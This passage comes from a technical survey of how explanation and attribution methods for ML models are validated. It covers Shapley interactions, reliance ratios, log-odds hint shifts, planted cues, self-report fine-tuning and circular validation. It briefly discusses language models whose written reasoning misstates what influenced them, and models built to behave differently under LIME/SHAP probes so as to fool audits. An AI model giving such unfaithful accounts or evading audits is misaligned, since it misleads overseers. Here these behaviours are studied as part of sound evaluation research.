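For the adding model, the three terms are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For the joint model, they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the stamp has no effect of its own. Shapley values don't show this, because they give each feature half of the combined effect. The joint model's stamp gets 0.25, the same value it would get in a model where the stamp supplied a quarter of every score on its own.

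Hasić and colleagues apply the formulas to models that take both an image and a text. On 47 dermatology cases answered by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, the combined effect made up 28–38% of the total size of the three terms, compared with about 7% in classifiers trained to use only the image or only the text. These percentages ignore whether a term is positive or negative, and they depend on which edited image and text stand in for absent ones. Even so, a method that reports only one number each for the image and the text would leave out a large part of the commercial model's behaviour.

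### The reliance ratio

The ratio that Fisher and colleagues use to measure one model's reliance compares two errors. Let $e_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's average error on ordinary examples, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ its average error when each example gets the cue's value from another, randomly chosen example. Then

$$\text{reliance ratio} = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the cue doubles the error. A ratio below 1 means that scrambling it reduces the error, for instance because the model treats a stamp as a sign of pneumonia when it is a sign of health. With 1,000 images, a researcher can average over all 999,000 ways of pairing one image with another image's stamp. A method that needs less computation is to split the images into two halves and swap the cue between them.

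The ratio depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. If scrambling the stamp raises the error from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5, but a rise from 20% to 24% gives only 1.2. The ratio is undefined for a model that makes no errors. Fisher and colleagues note that one can use the difference between the two errors instead, and that many of their results still hold.

Both versions measure how much the cue helps the model answer correctly, which can differ from how much it affects the output. Suppose the labels are assigned by coin flip and the model outputs "pneumonia" whenever it finds a stamp. Its error is 50% before and after scrambling, so its ratio is 1, although the stamp determines every answer. To detect this reliance, researchers would have to measure changes in the output.

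The choice of error measure can also change the result. Suppose half of the images have a stamp and a cloudy lung, the other half have neither, and the labels match. Scrambling the stamps raises the average absolute error by 0.25 for both the switching model and the adding model. The average squared error rises by 0.25 for the switching model but by 0.125 for the adding model, because squaring gives extra weight to large mistakes.

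### Inputs that could not occur

Scrambling the stamps in that dataset also produces clear lungs with a stamp and cloudy lungs without one, neither of which appears in the original data. It raises the error rates of the four models that agreed on every training image (f = C, f = T, OR and AND) by 50, 0, 25 and 25 percentage points respectively. The differences between the models come entirely from these new combinations.

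Critics say that a model's response to such images may be arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the objection in its title, and its mathematics helps to show when the problem is serious. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with weight $\beta_j$ on feature $j$, the expected rise in total squared error after shuffling is

$$2\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

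The rise in error depends only on the feature's weight and how much the feature varies. This matches the example of two identical features in the previous section, where shuffling $x_1$ added $2w^2$ to the error. A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so its behaviour on ordinary inputs determines its behaviour on impossible ones, whereas a neural network's output can be arbitrary where it had no training data.

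Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the ratio, now shares the objection. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026), she and her co-authors call methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed and offer alternatives, including a conditional form of the ratio. In general, conditional shuffling exchanges a feature's values only between examples that are otherwise alike, so a stamp might move from one cloudy lung to another but not to a clear one.

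The conditional ratio, however, measures reliance on information in the cue that the other features don't supply, which is how Fisher and colleagues describe their own conditional version. If every cloudy lung has a stamp and no clear lung does, exchanging stamps between similar images changes nothing. All four models would then show no reliance on the stamp, even f = C, which uses only the stamp.

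A researcher who wants to know what the cue adds on realistic inputs should use the conditional version. One who wants to know whether the classifier would fail if the hospital stopped stamping its X-rays should test it on the unusual images, because such images would become common after that change.

### Dividing credit for accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also relabelled images so that both a bird's appearance and the planted mark predicted the new labels. If images keep their original labels with probability $r = 0.7$, the bird's appearance predicts the new label 70% of the time, while the mark predicts it perfectly.

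They use Shapley values to limit how much of the credit the mark should get. The value they divide is accuracy, not the model's output. Let $M$ be the marked region, $O$ the rest of the image and $a(S)$ the accuracy when only the features in $S$ are available. The mark's value is

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\right]$$

For a classifier with accuracy $p$, Zhou and colleagues take $a(\varnothing)$ to be 0.5, the level of guessing, and both $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ to be $p$. Without the mark, accuracy can be at most $r$. The total to divide is $p - 0.5$, so

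$$\text{share of the mark} \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For a perfect classifier, this is $1.5 - r$, so the mark must get all the credit at $r = 0.5$ and at least 80% at $r = 0.7$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 120 models with five kinds of mark and six values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1. All exceeded 95% accuracy. With a watermark, SHAP's attribution to the marked region fell as $r$ rose, as expected if the models made more use of the birds. Plain gradients followed the predicted range only on images that had the watermark. For the other marks, neither method showed this trend. Whether the two species looked alike also made no clear difference, although a model should find very different birds easier to tell apart by appearance.

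The limits are loose, however. The proof for planted cues shows that a perfect classifier must follow the mark on every image if $r$ is between 0.5 and 1. If a missing mark is replaced at random, the classifier can only guess, so $a(O)$ is 0.5 and the mark should get all the credit. The 80% minimum applies only if the replacement mark is a guess based on the bird. So at $r = 0.7$, an explainer can stay within the limits while giving a fifth of the credit to pixels that never changed the classifier's answer.

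The opposite problem arises at $r = 1$, where the labels are the original ones. A model could ignore the mark, but the formula would still give the mark at least half of the credit because it assumes that the model can reach full accuracy from the mark alone. SHAP also divides up the model's output, not its accuracy, so a value outside the limits doesn't prove that the SHAP calculation is wrong.

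### The shift in log-odds

For a language model that answers partly at random, a natural measure of a hint's strength is the change in the *log-odds* of the hinted answer. If $p_0$ is the probability of that answer without the hint and $p_1$ its probability with the hint, the shift is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A shift of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds by $e^\Delta$. This measure is useful if hints of the same kind produce similar shifts whatever the model's odds were before the hint. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

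The researchers used three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model they chose 800 multiple-choice questions and one answer to each, right or wrong, so that the model's initial probability of giving that answer ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1. Then they added a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or "my dog" thought this was the answer. They sampled 500 responses per question and condition from Qwen and Gemma, and 200 from SmolLM3.

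Between initial probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the average shift in log-odds was roughly constant for every model and source. Averaged over all questions, hints from the dog shifted the log-odds by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and hints from the professor shifted them by 3.86 and 3.42. The hints left the relative probabilities of the other three answers almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues chose the range from 0.1 to 0.9 after looking at the curves, so the roughly constant shift needs confirming on new data. It also holds only on average, since individual questions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 for Qwen's response to the dog.

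The table converts a shift of 2.40, which multiplies the odds by 11, into probabilities. The last two columns show how often the usual rule from hint tests would count the hint as influential. If the two runs are independent, this rate is $(1 - p_0)\,p_1$.

| Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Rise | Counted as influenced | Counted if the hint had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
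| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 59% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 46% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |

The hint is equally strong in every row, but it counts as influential under the rule in 10% to 59% of cases. A weaker hint can therefore appear more influential than a stronger one. A shift of only 1 would count in 37% of cases on questions where the model starts at 0.5, while the professor's shift of 3.86 would count in 10% where it starts at 0.9. So a model may seem easily led just because it is unsure of its answers.

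Removing the randomness doesn't solve this. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and the hinted answer starts at 0.2 with a rival at 0.7. A hint that multiplies the hinted answer's odds by 11 puts it well ahead, so the model changes its answer. If the hinted answer starts at 0.05 and the rival at 0.9, the same hint doesn't change the model's answer. The rule would then record complete influence on the first question and none on the second.

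The log-odds scale can make negligible changes look large. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a shift of 2.3, almost as large as the dog's effect on Qwen, but few users would notice it. The choice of scale also affects whether two cues seem to work together. Suppose an answer starts with log-odds of −4, a probability of about 2%, and each of two hints adds 2 to the log-odds. Either hint alone raises the probability to 12%, while both raise it to 50%. The hints appear to reinforce each other on the probability scale even though their effects on the log-odds only add.

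Very high and very low probabilities are also hard to measure. If the hinted answer appears in all 500 samples, its estimated log-odds would be infinite, so Guo and colleagues add half a count to each side:

$$\ln\frac{k + 1/2}{n - k + 1/2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples out of $n$ that give the answer. With 500 samples, the result cannot exceed 6.9. If 499 samples give the answer without the hint, the largest shift the experiment can measure is therefore 1.1, however strong the hint is. An answer that never appears in either condition gets a shift of zero, even if the hint made it ten times as likely.

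The measure can reveal unexpected reliance because it has a sign and a size. Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that a predictor was right 25% of the time on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing. The predictor's advice still shifted Qwen's log-odds by 2.70 and Gemma's by 1.59. If a model wrote that it had ignored the predictor for being this inaccurate, the explanation would sound sensible but would usually be wrong.

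When the hint was attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift fell to 0.44 in both models. But the hint moved the models towards the suggested answer on some questions and away from it on others, so the small average does not mean the models mostly ignored the hint.

Different sources produced similar shifts on a given question. Qwen's response to the dog correlated at 0.86 with its response to the friend, and Guo and colleagues could predict the shift one source caused on a question fairly well from the shifts the other two caused. If this holds more widely, researchers could combine evidence from related hints and need fewer samples for each. But Guo and colleagues tested only small models and multiple-choice questions, so larger models may behave differently.

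### Building models that rely on a cue to different degrees

Researchers can also train a series of models in which they expect reliance to increase. *Hide and Seek*, whose coloured blocks came up earlier, trained a separate network at each of eleven planting rates from 0% to 100%. It measures growing reliance by the gap

$$\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate}$$

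The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the network comes to depend on the block. But it also depends on how many test images have a block. Suppose a network always follows the block when there is one and is right on 80% of clean images. With blocks on 10% of the test images, the gap is −2 points. With blocks on 50%, it is −10 points, although the network treats each image with a block the same way. Testing every network on the same two sets, one with a block on every image and one with none, would avoid this.

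Researchers control the incentive to use the block through the planting rate, but they still have to measure how much the network relies on the block. A network trained with blocks on half of its images could follow them every time or hardly at all.

The paper's own explainer had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets. TCAV had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42, and those for the three versions of another method ranged from −0.84 to 0.71. Two of those versions had a positive correlation on one dataset and a negative one on the other, so testing them on only one could have been very misleading. But with only eleven networks, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.96.

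Zhou and colleagues varied reliance within a single training run. When the labels are random, a model's accuracy can rise only as it learns to use the planted mark, so attribution to the mark should rise too. Attribution rose most consistently for SHAP with watermarks, while the other combinations of method and mark showed weak or noisy trends.

They also kept the models' reliance high while making the mark easier or harder to see, for example by changing the watermark's font size. A good explainer's scores should stay the same, but SHAP gave larger watermarks more credit. An explainer like this could pass a test of graded reliance just because the stronger cues were also more visible. It would also be least useful for faint marks, which people are most likely to miss.

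### Training a model to weigh attributes

The most precise control over degrees of reliance comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using weights that the researchers had drawn at random, then asked the models what the weights were. The procedure went like this:

1. Invent 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
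2. Draw a weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character prefers the option with the higher weighted total.
3. Fine-tune the model on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing it the weights.
4. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, and estimate the weights it is using with logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices.
5. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and compare its reports with the estimated weights.

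The fourth step is the validator. The estimated weights correlated with the weights the researchers had drawn at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so training had worked well but imperfectly. Comparing the reports with the drawn weights would have penalised a model for accurately describing a preference it had learned slightly wrong.

The models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated weights. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess his preferences. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for decisions that the models had never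 been trained to make in a particular way, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

These results show that the reports contain real information about how the models choose, but not how the models produce the reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on choices might also have taught a model to describe itself accurately without inspecting its own workings. The reports also describe a general policy, so they can be right on average and wrong about a particular choice.

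The validator assumes that the attributes' effects add up, which suits these models because their training choices followed a weighted total. Another model might use ceiling height only for large flats, a conditional rule like the joint model's use of its stamp. Logistic regression would then give ceiling height a single middling weight, and the model would lose marks for describing its real rule.

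### Scoring an explainer against degrees of reliance

When the truth is a matter of degree, researchers can't just count right and wrong explanations. A common choice is *rank correlation*, which measures whether the explainer puts cues or cases in the right order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's true rank and its rank according to the explainer, and there are $n$ items without ties, then

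$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In its main test, *Hide and Seek* compares explainers in this way across 26 facial features and two classes. Its own method scored 0.615 on one network, against 0.319 for TCAV. Rank correlation suits the paper's method because the paper advises users to compare the order of the method's scores, not their values.

An explainer can have a perfect rank correlation and still badly misstate the size of each effect. Suppose four hints shift a model's log-odds by 0, 1, 2 and 4. One explainer reports 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which is the right order but understates every nonzero effect tenfold. Another reports 0, 2, 1 and 4. Its rank correlation is only 0.8, but it is never wrong by more than 1. The first explainer is more useful for deciding which hint to remove first, and the second for deciding whether any hint is strong enough to worry about. The correlation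 that Plunkett and colleagues use also ignores scale, since halving every reported weight would leave it unchanged.

Researchers can test whether an explainer reports the right size of shift by checking its *calibration*. They group the cases in which it reports a shift of about 1, measure the average true shift in that group, and repeat this for other values. The explainer is well calibrated if the average true shift in each group matches the reported shift. Many attribution scores have no natural unit, so researchers first have to use separate cases to fit a conversion from scores to shifts.

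Written reasoning is harder to score because a text often either mentions a hint or doesn't. Researchers can plot the mention rate against the size of the shift to see whether texts mention stronger influences more often. To call an omission an error, they have to decide how large an influence must be before a text should mention it. They might choose a log-odds shift of 0.69, which doubles the odds, but experiments can't determine which threshold is right.

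Measurements of a model's reliance also need error bars. If a hint raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.73, the shift is about 2.4 in log-odds. With 500 samples in each condition, the 95% margin of error on that shift is about ±0.3. With ten samples, it is about ±1.9, almost as large as the shift.

This noise limits how well any explainer can score. If true shifts have standard deviation $\sigma$ and measurement errors have standard deviation $\epsilon$, independent of the shifts, then even an explainer that reports every true shift exactly will have an expected correlation of about

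$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1.2$, this is about 0.99 for 500 samples and 0.78 for ten. The same applies to the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study, which estimated each set from 50 choices. If those estimates correlated at 0.9 with the weights the model was using, a measured score of 0.54 would correspond to a true score of 0.60.

Errors shared by two measurements can also raise the correlation between them. Guo and colleagues measured responses to the dog and the friend against the same set of answers given without a hint. If the target answer happened to appear too rarely in that set, both shifts looked too large. Using separate halves of the set for the two sources lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.86 in Qwen and from 0.86 to 0.78 in SmolLM3. Researchers should likewise avoid using the same runs for both the explainer and the truth.

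Many tests avoid measuring degrees of reliance by keeping only clear cases. Adebayo and colleagues used models with spurious scores above 0.85 or below 0.1. Hasić and colleagues planted cues that contradicted the other evidence and kept only the test inputs on which the classifier followed the cue. These made up 83%, 77% and 97% of the total for three cues. In the inputs they dropped, the cue may still have shifted the classifier's score without deciding the answer.

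Clear cases have more reliable labels, but they can't show how an explainer handles partial reliance. For example, one explainer might raise an alarm whenever reliance exceeds 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another only when it exceeds 0.8. Both would get perfect scores on a test that uses only models below 0.1 and above 0.85, but at a reliance of 0.5, only the first would raise an alarm. A hospital checking its own classifier has no reason to expect its reliance to be near either extreme.

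Researchers can keep cases of partial reliance and give less weight to those they measured less precisely. They can also report results separately for weak, moderate and strong reliance, which would show how strongly a model has to rely on a cue before an explainer detects it.

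## When the check and the explanation share their errors

A validator can confirm an explanation because both are right or because both make the same mistake. A check is *circular* if the validator would probably agree with the explainer even if the explainer were wrong. This depends on whether the two methods go wrong on the same cases, which may happen even if they look unrelated and may not happen even if they have much in common.

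### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a validator confirms 90% of an explainer's true claims and 10% of its false ones. A true claim is then nine times as likely to be confirmed as a false one. If half of the explainer's claims are true, confirmation raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose the validator also repeats the explainer's mistake in 80% of the cases where the explainer is wrong. In the other 20% it works as before, so it confirms

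$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of the false claims. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.1, and agreement raises the probability only from 50% to 52%.

| Validators that agree with the explainer | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with separate errors | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| One that shares the explainer's errors | 90% | 82% | 1.1 |
| Two, each with separate errors | 81% | 1% | 81 |
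| Two that share the same errors | 81% | 80.2% | 1.01 |

A second validator adds almost nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Disagreement is also less informative in that case, because the validator rejects 18% of false claims and 10% of true ones.

To measure how often a validator confirms false claims, researchers need false claims that the explainer actually made. A validator might reject nearly every claim about a randomly chosen image patch and still confirm most of the explainer's errors.

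### A grey patch

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9 based on the lungs and does not use the stamp on the image. Its training images contained no grey squares, and a small grey patch lowers the score by 0.3 whatever the patch covers.

A model gives a stamped X-ray a score of 0.9. A masking explainer covers the stamp with grey, records that the score falls to 0.6, and reports that the stamp contributed 0.3. A deletion test covers the stamp with the same grey, so it gets the same fall, and it would agree with the explainer on other X-rays for the same reason. But if researchers instead fill the area with the same corner of an unstamped X-ray, the score stays at 0.9. The explainer's claim is therefore false, because the fall came from the grey patch.

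Covering another part of the image would also expose this error, since the score would again fall by 0.3. But this control works only if the patch has about the same effect everywhere. Suppose instead that the grey patch lowers the score by 0.3 on the dark background, where it stands out, and by 0.1 on paler tissue. The table shows how far the score falls in each case.

| Area replaced | Grey, same effect everywhere | Grey, stronger on dark areas | Natural replacement |
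|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp in a dark corner | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dark corner without a stamp | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pale tissue of the shoulder | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the second case, comparing the stamp with randomly placed patches would support the false claim, because the stamp would seem more important than most of them. Researchers would have to compare it with an unstamped dark corner instead.

The natural replacement shows that the score doesn't depend on the stamp being there. It doesn't rule out every kind of reliance, because the OR model's score wouldn't change under the same replacement either.

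### Explainers that match their tests

The grey patch misleads both methods because they use the same operation. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show that a test can favour an explainer even more directly. Many tests use an explainer's importance scores $I$ to predict the model's output $m(n)$ on altered versions $n$ of an input $x$, then measure an error such as

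$$\sum_n \left(m(n) - \left[m(x) + I \cdot (n - x)\right]\right)^2$$

An explainer defined as minimising this error will always score best on it, so the choice of how to alter the inputs decides which explainer comes first. If researchers alter the inputs with random Gaussian noise, a form of LIME scores best. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the best explainer becomes the gradient. If they replace features with their dataset averages and use the right weights, SHAP scores best.

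The size of the error is still informative. If even the winning explainer predicts the model's outputs badly, no single set of importance scores describes the model well around that input.

Results from Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, suggest that this kind of match affects real comparisons. They tested explainers on images, sound and recordings of brain activity, with three ways of replacing features. The first sets features to zero, and the second estimates them from their neighbours. The third, their own, takes values from an *adversarial* copy of the input, altered slightly to increase the model's error. For each of six kinds of data, the explainer that scored best with the adversarial copy did not score best with either other method.

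Integrated gradients, which usually measures change from a baseline of zeros, came first in three of the six comparisons that set features to zero. With adversarial copies it never came first, and the winners were all versions of the gradient or of SmoothGrad. This is to be expected, because a small change of size $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the model's error by about $\epsilon|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the error with respect to feature $i$. Ranking features by the size of their gradients is therefore close to optimal. Six comparisons are too few to establish the pattern, and larger adversarial changes would weaken the link between gradient size and the increase in error.

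### Training on the test

Developers can also train an explainer on the scores that will judge it. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, do this with ten faithfulness metrics, all of which measure how a model's output changes when features are removed or restored:

1. Run several existing explainers on each input and discard near-duplicate explanations.
2. Score the rest on all ten metrics, and discard any explanation that falls below a threshold on even one.
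3. Train a network to imitate the explanations that remain.
4. Gradually shift the training towards a second goal, that the total score of a group of features should correlate with the change in output when that group is removed.
5. Rank the trained network against the existing explainers on the same ten metrics.

DeepFaith came first or joint first on all 12 tasks. The network had not seen the evaluation inputs in training, so it had not memorised them. But testing on new inputs doesn't remove errors in the metrics. If grey patches lower a classifier's score on every image, an explainer that has learned their effects will also do well on new images.

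Good results on these metrics show that the training worked. But the comparison favored DeepFaith, because LIME and one version of SHAP had only ten samples per explanation, while Bastings and colleagues gave LIME 3,000.

Guo and colleagues describe the best possible explanation under these metrics as a ground truth. Their theorem assumes that one set of scores is optimal for every choice of feature groups. Their proof implies that, with such scores, a group with a higher total score must have at least as large an effect when removed. No such scores exist for the four-feature model from Shanklin and colleagues, in which features 1 and 2 have larger effects individually but features 3 and 4 have a larger effect together.

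The trained explainers were often far from any such optimum. One test measures how well feature scores correlate with the effects of removing features, with 1 as a perfect score. DeepFaith averaged 0.788 on this test for a small health dataset, but only 0.026 for one network on ImageNet.

### Letting the explainer choose what to test

Researchers often use an explainer to find a suspicious cue and then test only that cue. Suppose a classifier relies on five cues and the explainer names one of them. A perfect test would confirm the explainer's claim, even though the explainer missed the other four cues. To find what it missed, researchers need to get a list of cues from another source, such as hospital records, or plant the cues themselves.

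Selection can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose an explainer estimates the effects of 100 cues, none of which matters, and its estimates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest estimate will be about 0.125 on average. A validator that reuses the same model outputs will confirm that effect, but on new images the estimate for that cue would average zero.

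Explanations of internal activity have a similar problem. If researchers train a direction so that activation patching along it changes the answer, repeating the patch mostly confirms that the training worked.

Developers may use the same language model to write an explanation and to judge it. Suppose a model chooses job applicants partly by gender but tends to treat personal qualities as good reasons for its choices. It explains one choice by citing the applicant's compassion. If the same model is then asked whether compassion accounts for the choice, it will probably say yes, and another model trained on similar text may do the same.

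The blind spot can also arise before anyone judges the explanation. If the language model that lists concepts for Matton and colleagues left out gender, their test would never change gender in the questions. Researchers can reduce this risk by setting the list themselves, using edited questions to measure what affected the answer, and having the judge decide only whether a text mentions a given concept. They can check these judgements against human labels.

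### When a shared method is harmless

If an explainer's output is defined as the effect of grey patches, only bugs and sampling errors can make it wrong about that effect. Covering the stamp with grey does lower the score by 0.3. A hospital that plans to hide its stamps behind grey boxes and keep the same classifier needs exactly this number.

It is a mistake to conclude from this number that the classifier relies on the stamp, because that claim also covers X-rays that never had a stamp or whose stamp was replaced by ordinary background. LIME and the gradient have the same problem when they score perfectly on tests that match their definitions. They may correctly describe how the model responds to noise or to tiny changes, but still mislead a user who wants to know what would happen without the stamp.

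Some overlap between explainer and validator is unavoidable, because the validator has to test the explainer's claim. The overlap is harmless if their errors are separate. For example, an explainer could use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a stamp, while a validator measures that effect by replacing the stamp with the corner of a real X-ray. The gradient may be wrong about large changes and the replacement may leave a visible seam, but there is no reason to expect these errors to occur on the same images.

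The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes a similar argument that the philosopher Ian Hacking made about microscopes. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through optical, electron and acoustic microscopes. These instruments work on different physical principles and have different systematic errors, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

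### Changing the operation

If an explainer and a validator agree only because they use the same operation, changing the operation should end the agreement. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore test explanations of language models' answers with two operations. Both keep the 20% of words that the explainer ranks highest. *Deletion* removes the remaining words, while *retrieval infill* replaces them with words from other examples, avoiding words that are known to indicate a particular answer. If $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, the share of the score that survives is

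$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{altered input}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

Basu and Chakraborty compare the retention for the explanation's words with the retention for 50 random word sets of the same size. The explanation's *win rate* is the share of random sets it beats.

In their example, a model gives a positive score of 0.78 to a review that calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, and 0.50 to an empty review. The explainer picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacing them with "a" and "an" gives a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

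The effect of changing the operation varied widely in their experiments on seven models and four English datasets.

| Model, task and explainer | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, same task, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
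| Qwen-2.5, whether one sentence follows from another, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For attention, changing the operation moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Most conclusions therefore stayed the same, but a developer who used only deletion could have drawn the wrong one about the first case in the table.

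The comparison with random sets catches errors like that of the uniform grey patch. In 120 tests of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with the usual raw scores, such as comprehensiveness. The verdicts differed in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%, because removing random parts of the text usually did at least as much damage as removing the selected parts. The number of disagreements depends on the thresholds for a favourable verdict, which were 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate.

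With deletion, 18 of 56 shorter explanations, which rank words by attention or gradients, had average win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these worse than random. But six of the 18 were within three percentage points of 50%, so chance might account for them, and only two were below 40%.

Two operations can still share an error. Both keep the same words and disturb everything else, so both test whether those words are sufficient. A string like "gorgeous a seductive an" is also hardly more natural than one with gaps. Basu and Chakraborty argue that agreement between the operations is reliable because it holds on clear cases. But the cases they call faithful are those with high win rates, and win rates are what they are trying to validate. Calling the other cases unfaithful because the gradient picks "a" over "gorgeous" assumes that the model uses the words people would use.

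A more direct test for circularity would take two versions of a masking explainer, one that uses grey patches and one that uses natural replacements, and score both with each kind of masking. If each version scored higher than the other under its own kind of masking, the scores would depend more on the shared method than on what the model relies on.

### Scoring explanations without altered inputs

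Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs altogether. Their method, AXE, measures how well the features named by an explanation predict the model's outputs on existing data:

1. Take the explainer's top features for one example.
2. Find the examples in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the first example from its outputs for these neighbours.
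4. Repeat this for every example, and report the share of correct predictions.

AXE was tested on ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. On ordinary data, each model bases its decisions on a protected attribute, either race or gender. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, it uses one or two harmless features, called *foils*. A good test should give a higher score to an explanation that names the protected attribute than to one that names a foil.

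AXE was right for all ten models. A test that measures how much the output changes when the explainer's top features change was right for seven, and a test that changes the features the explainer ranks as unimportant was right for three. Rawal and colleagues conclude that models designed to fool LIME and SHAP also fool these two tests. The results show that the tests are unreliable here, but 10 correct verdicts out of 20 is close to what guessing would give, whereas tests that fully shared the explainers' errors would have been wrong almost every time.

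AXE has a different weakness. A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it, so if the stamp and the cloudy lung always occur together, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation of f = C that names the lung.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), presents AXE as a way to distinguish models that perform similarly but work differently. But AXE's inputs are the data, the predictions and the explanations, so if two models make identical predictions on the dataset, it must give any explanation the same score for both.

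Developers could also train an explainer on AXE. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for half of the images, and the data include ten features unrelated to its predictions. For any one image, each of these features has about a 50% chance of giving neighbours whose majority matches the model's output. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

An explainer that picked a successful feature for each image would get a nearly perfect score without naming anything the model uses.

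AXE is most useful alongside a test that changes inputs, because the two tend to fail in different ways. It would be a poor check on an explainer that ranks features by their correlation with the model's output.

### Controls and cues fixed in advance

Researchers can detect shared errors by giving a validator claims they know to be false, but the choice of false claim matters. Hsieh and colleagues used random explanations as a control. Their test replaces the highest-ranked features first, then the lowest-ranked first, and compares the model's accuracy in the two runs. A random ranking should give no difference on average. Their adversarial method generally gave a difference closer to zero than the other two methods did, which they interpret as a sign of less bias.

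The top and bottom of a random ranking are both random groups of features, so the average difference between them is zero for every replacement method, however biased. A grey patch that lowers every score by 0.3 would pass the check. Differences from zero may mostly reflect chance. Hsieh and colleagues do warn that another of their checks, whether an operation ranks explainers consistently, cannot prove a lack of bias.

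A better control imitates the mistakes that explainers make. For example, researchers could draw a map that highlights sharp edges without using the model, then present it as an explanation of a model known to ignore edges. If a validator gives this map a high score, it will probably also give high scores to explainers that tend to highlight edges.

Fixing the cue in advance prevents the explainer from choosing an easy test. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) test for *explanatory inversion*, in which an explainer works backwards from the model's answer instead of showing how the input led to it. After the model is trained, they add a feature to the data that is a multiple of the model's output plus random noise. The feature correlates with the answer, but the model could not have learned that correlation, so any credit the explainer gives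 the feature is meant to count as a false alarm.

Researchers still have to check that the feature has no effect on the model. A network processes every pixel, so a bright dot in the corner could change its output even if no training image contained one.

Tan and colleagues combine two measurements into an inversion score, where lower is better:

$$\text{inversion} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

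$R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the model's output as that feature varies. $F$ is the average effect of masking each feature, weighted by that feature's attribution.

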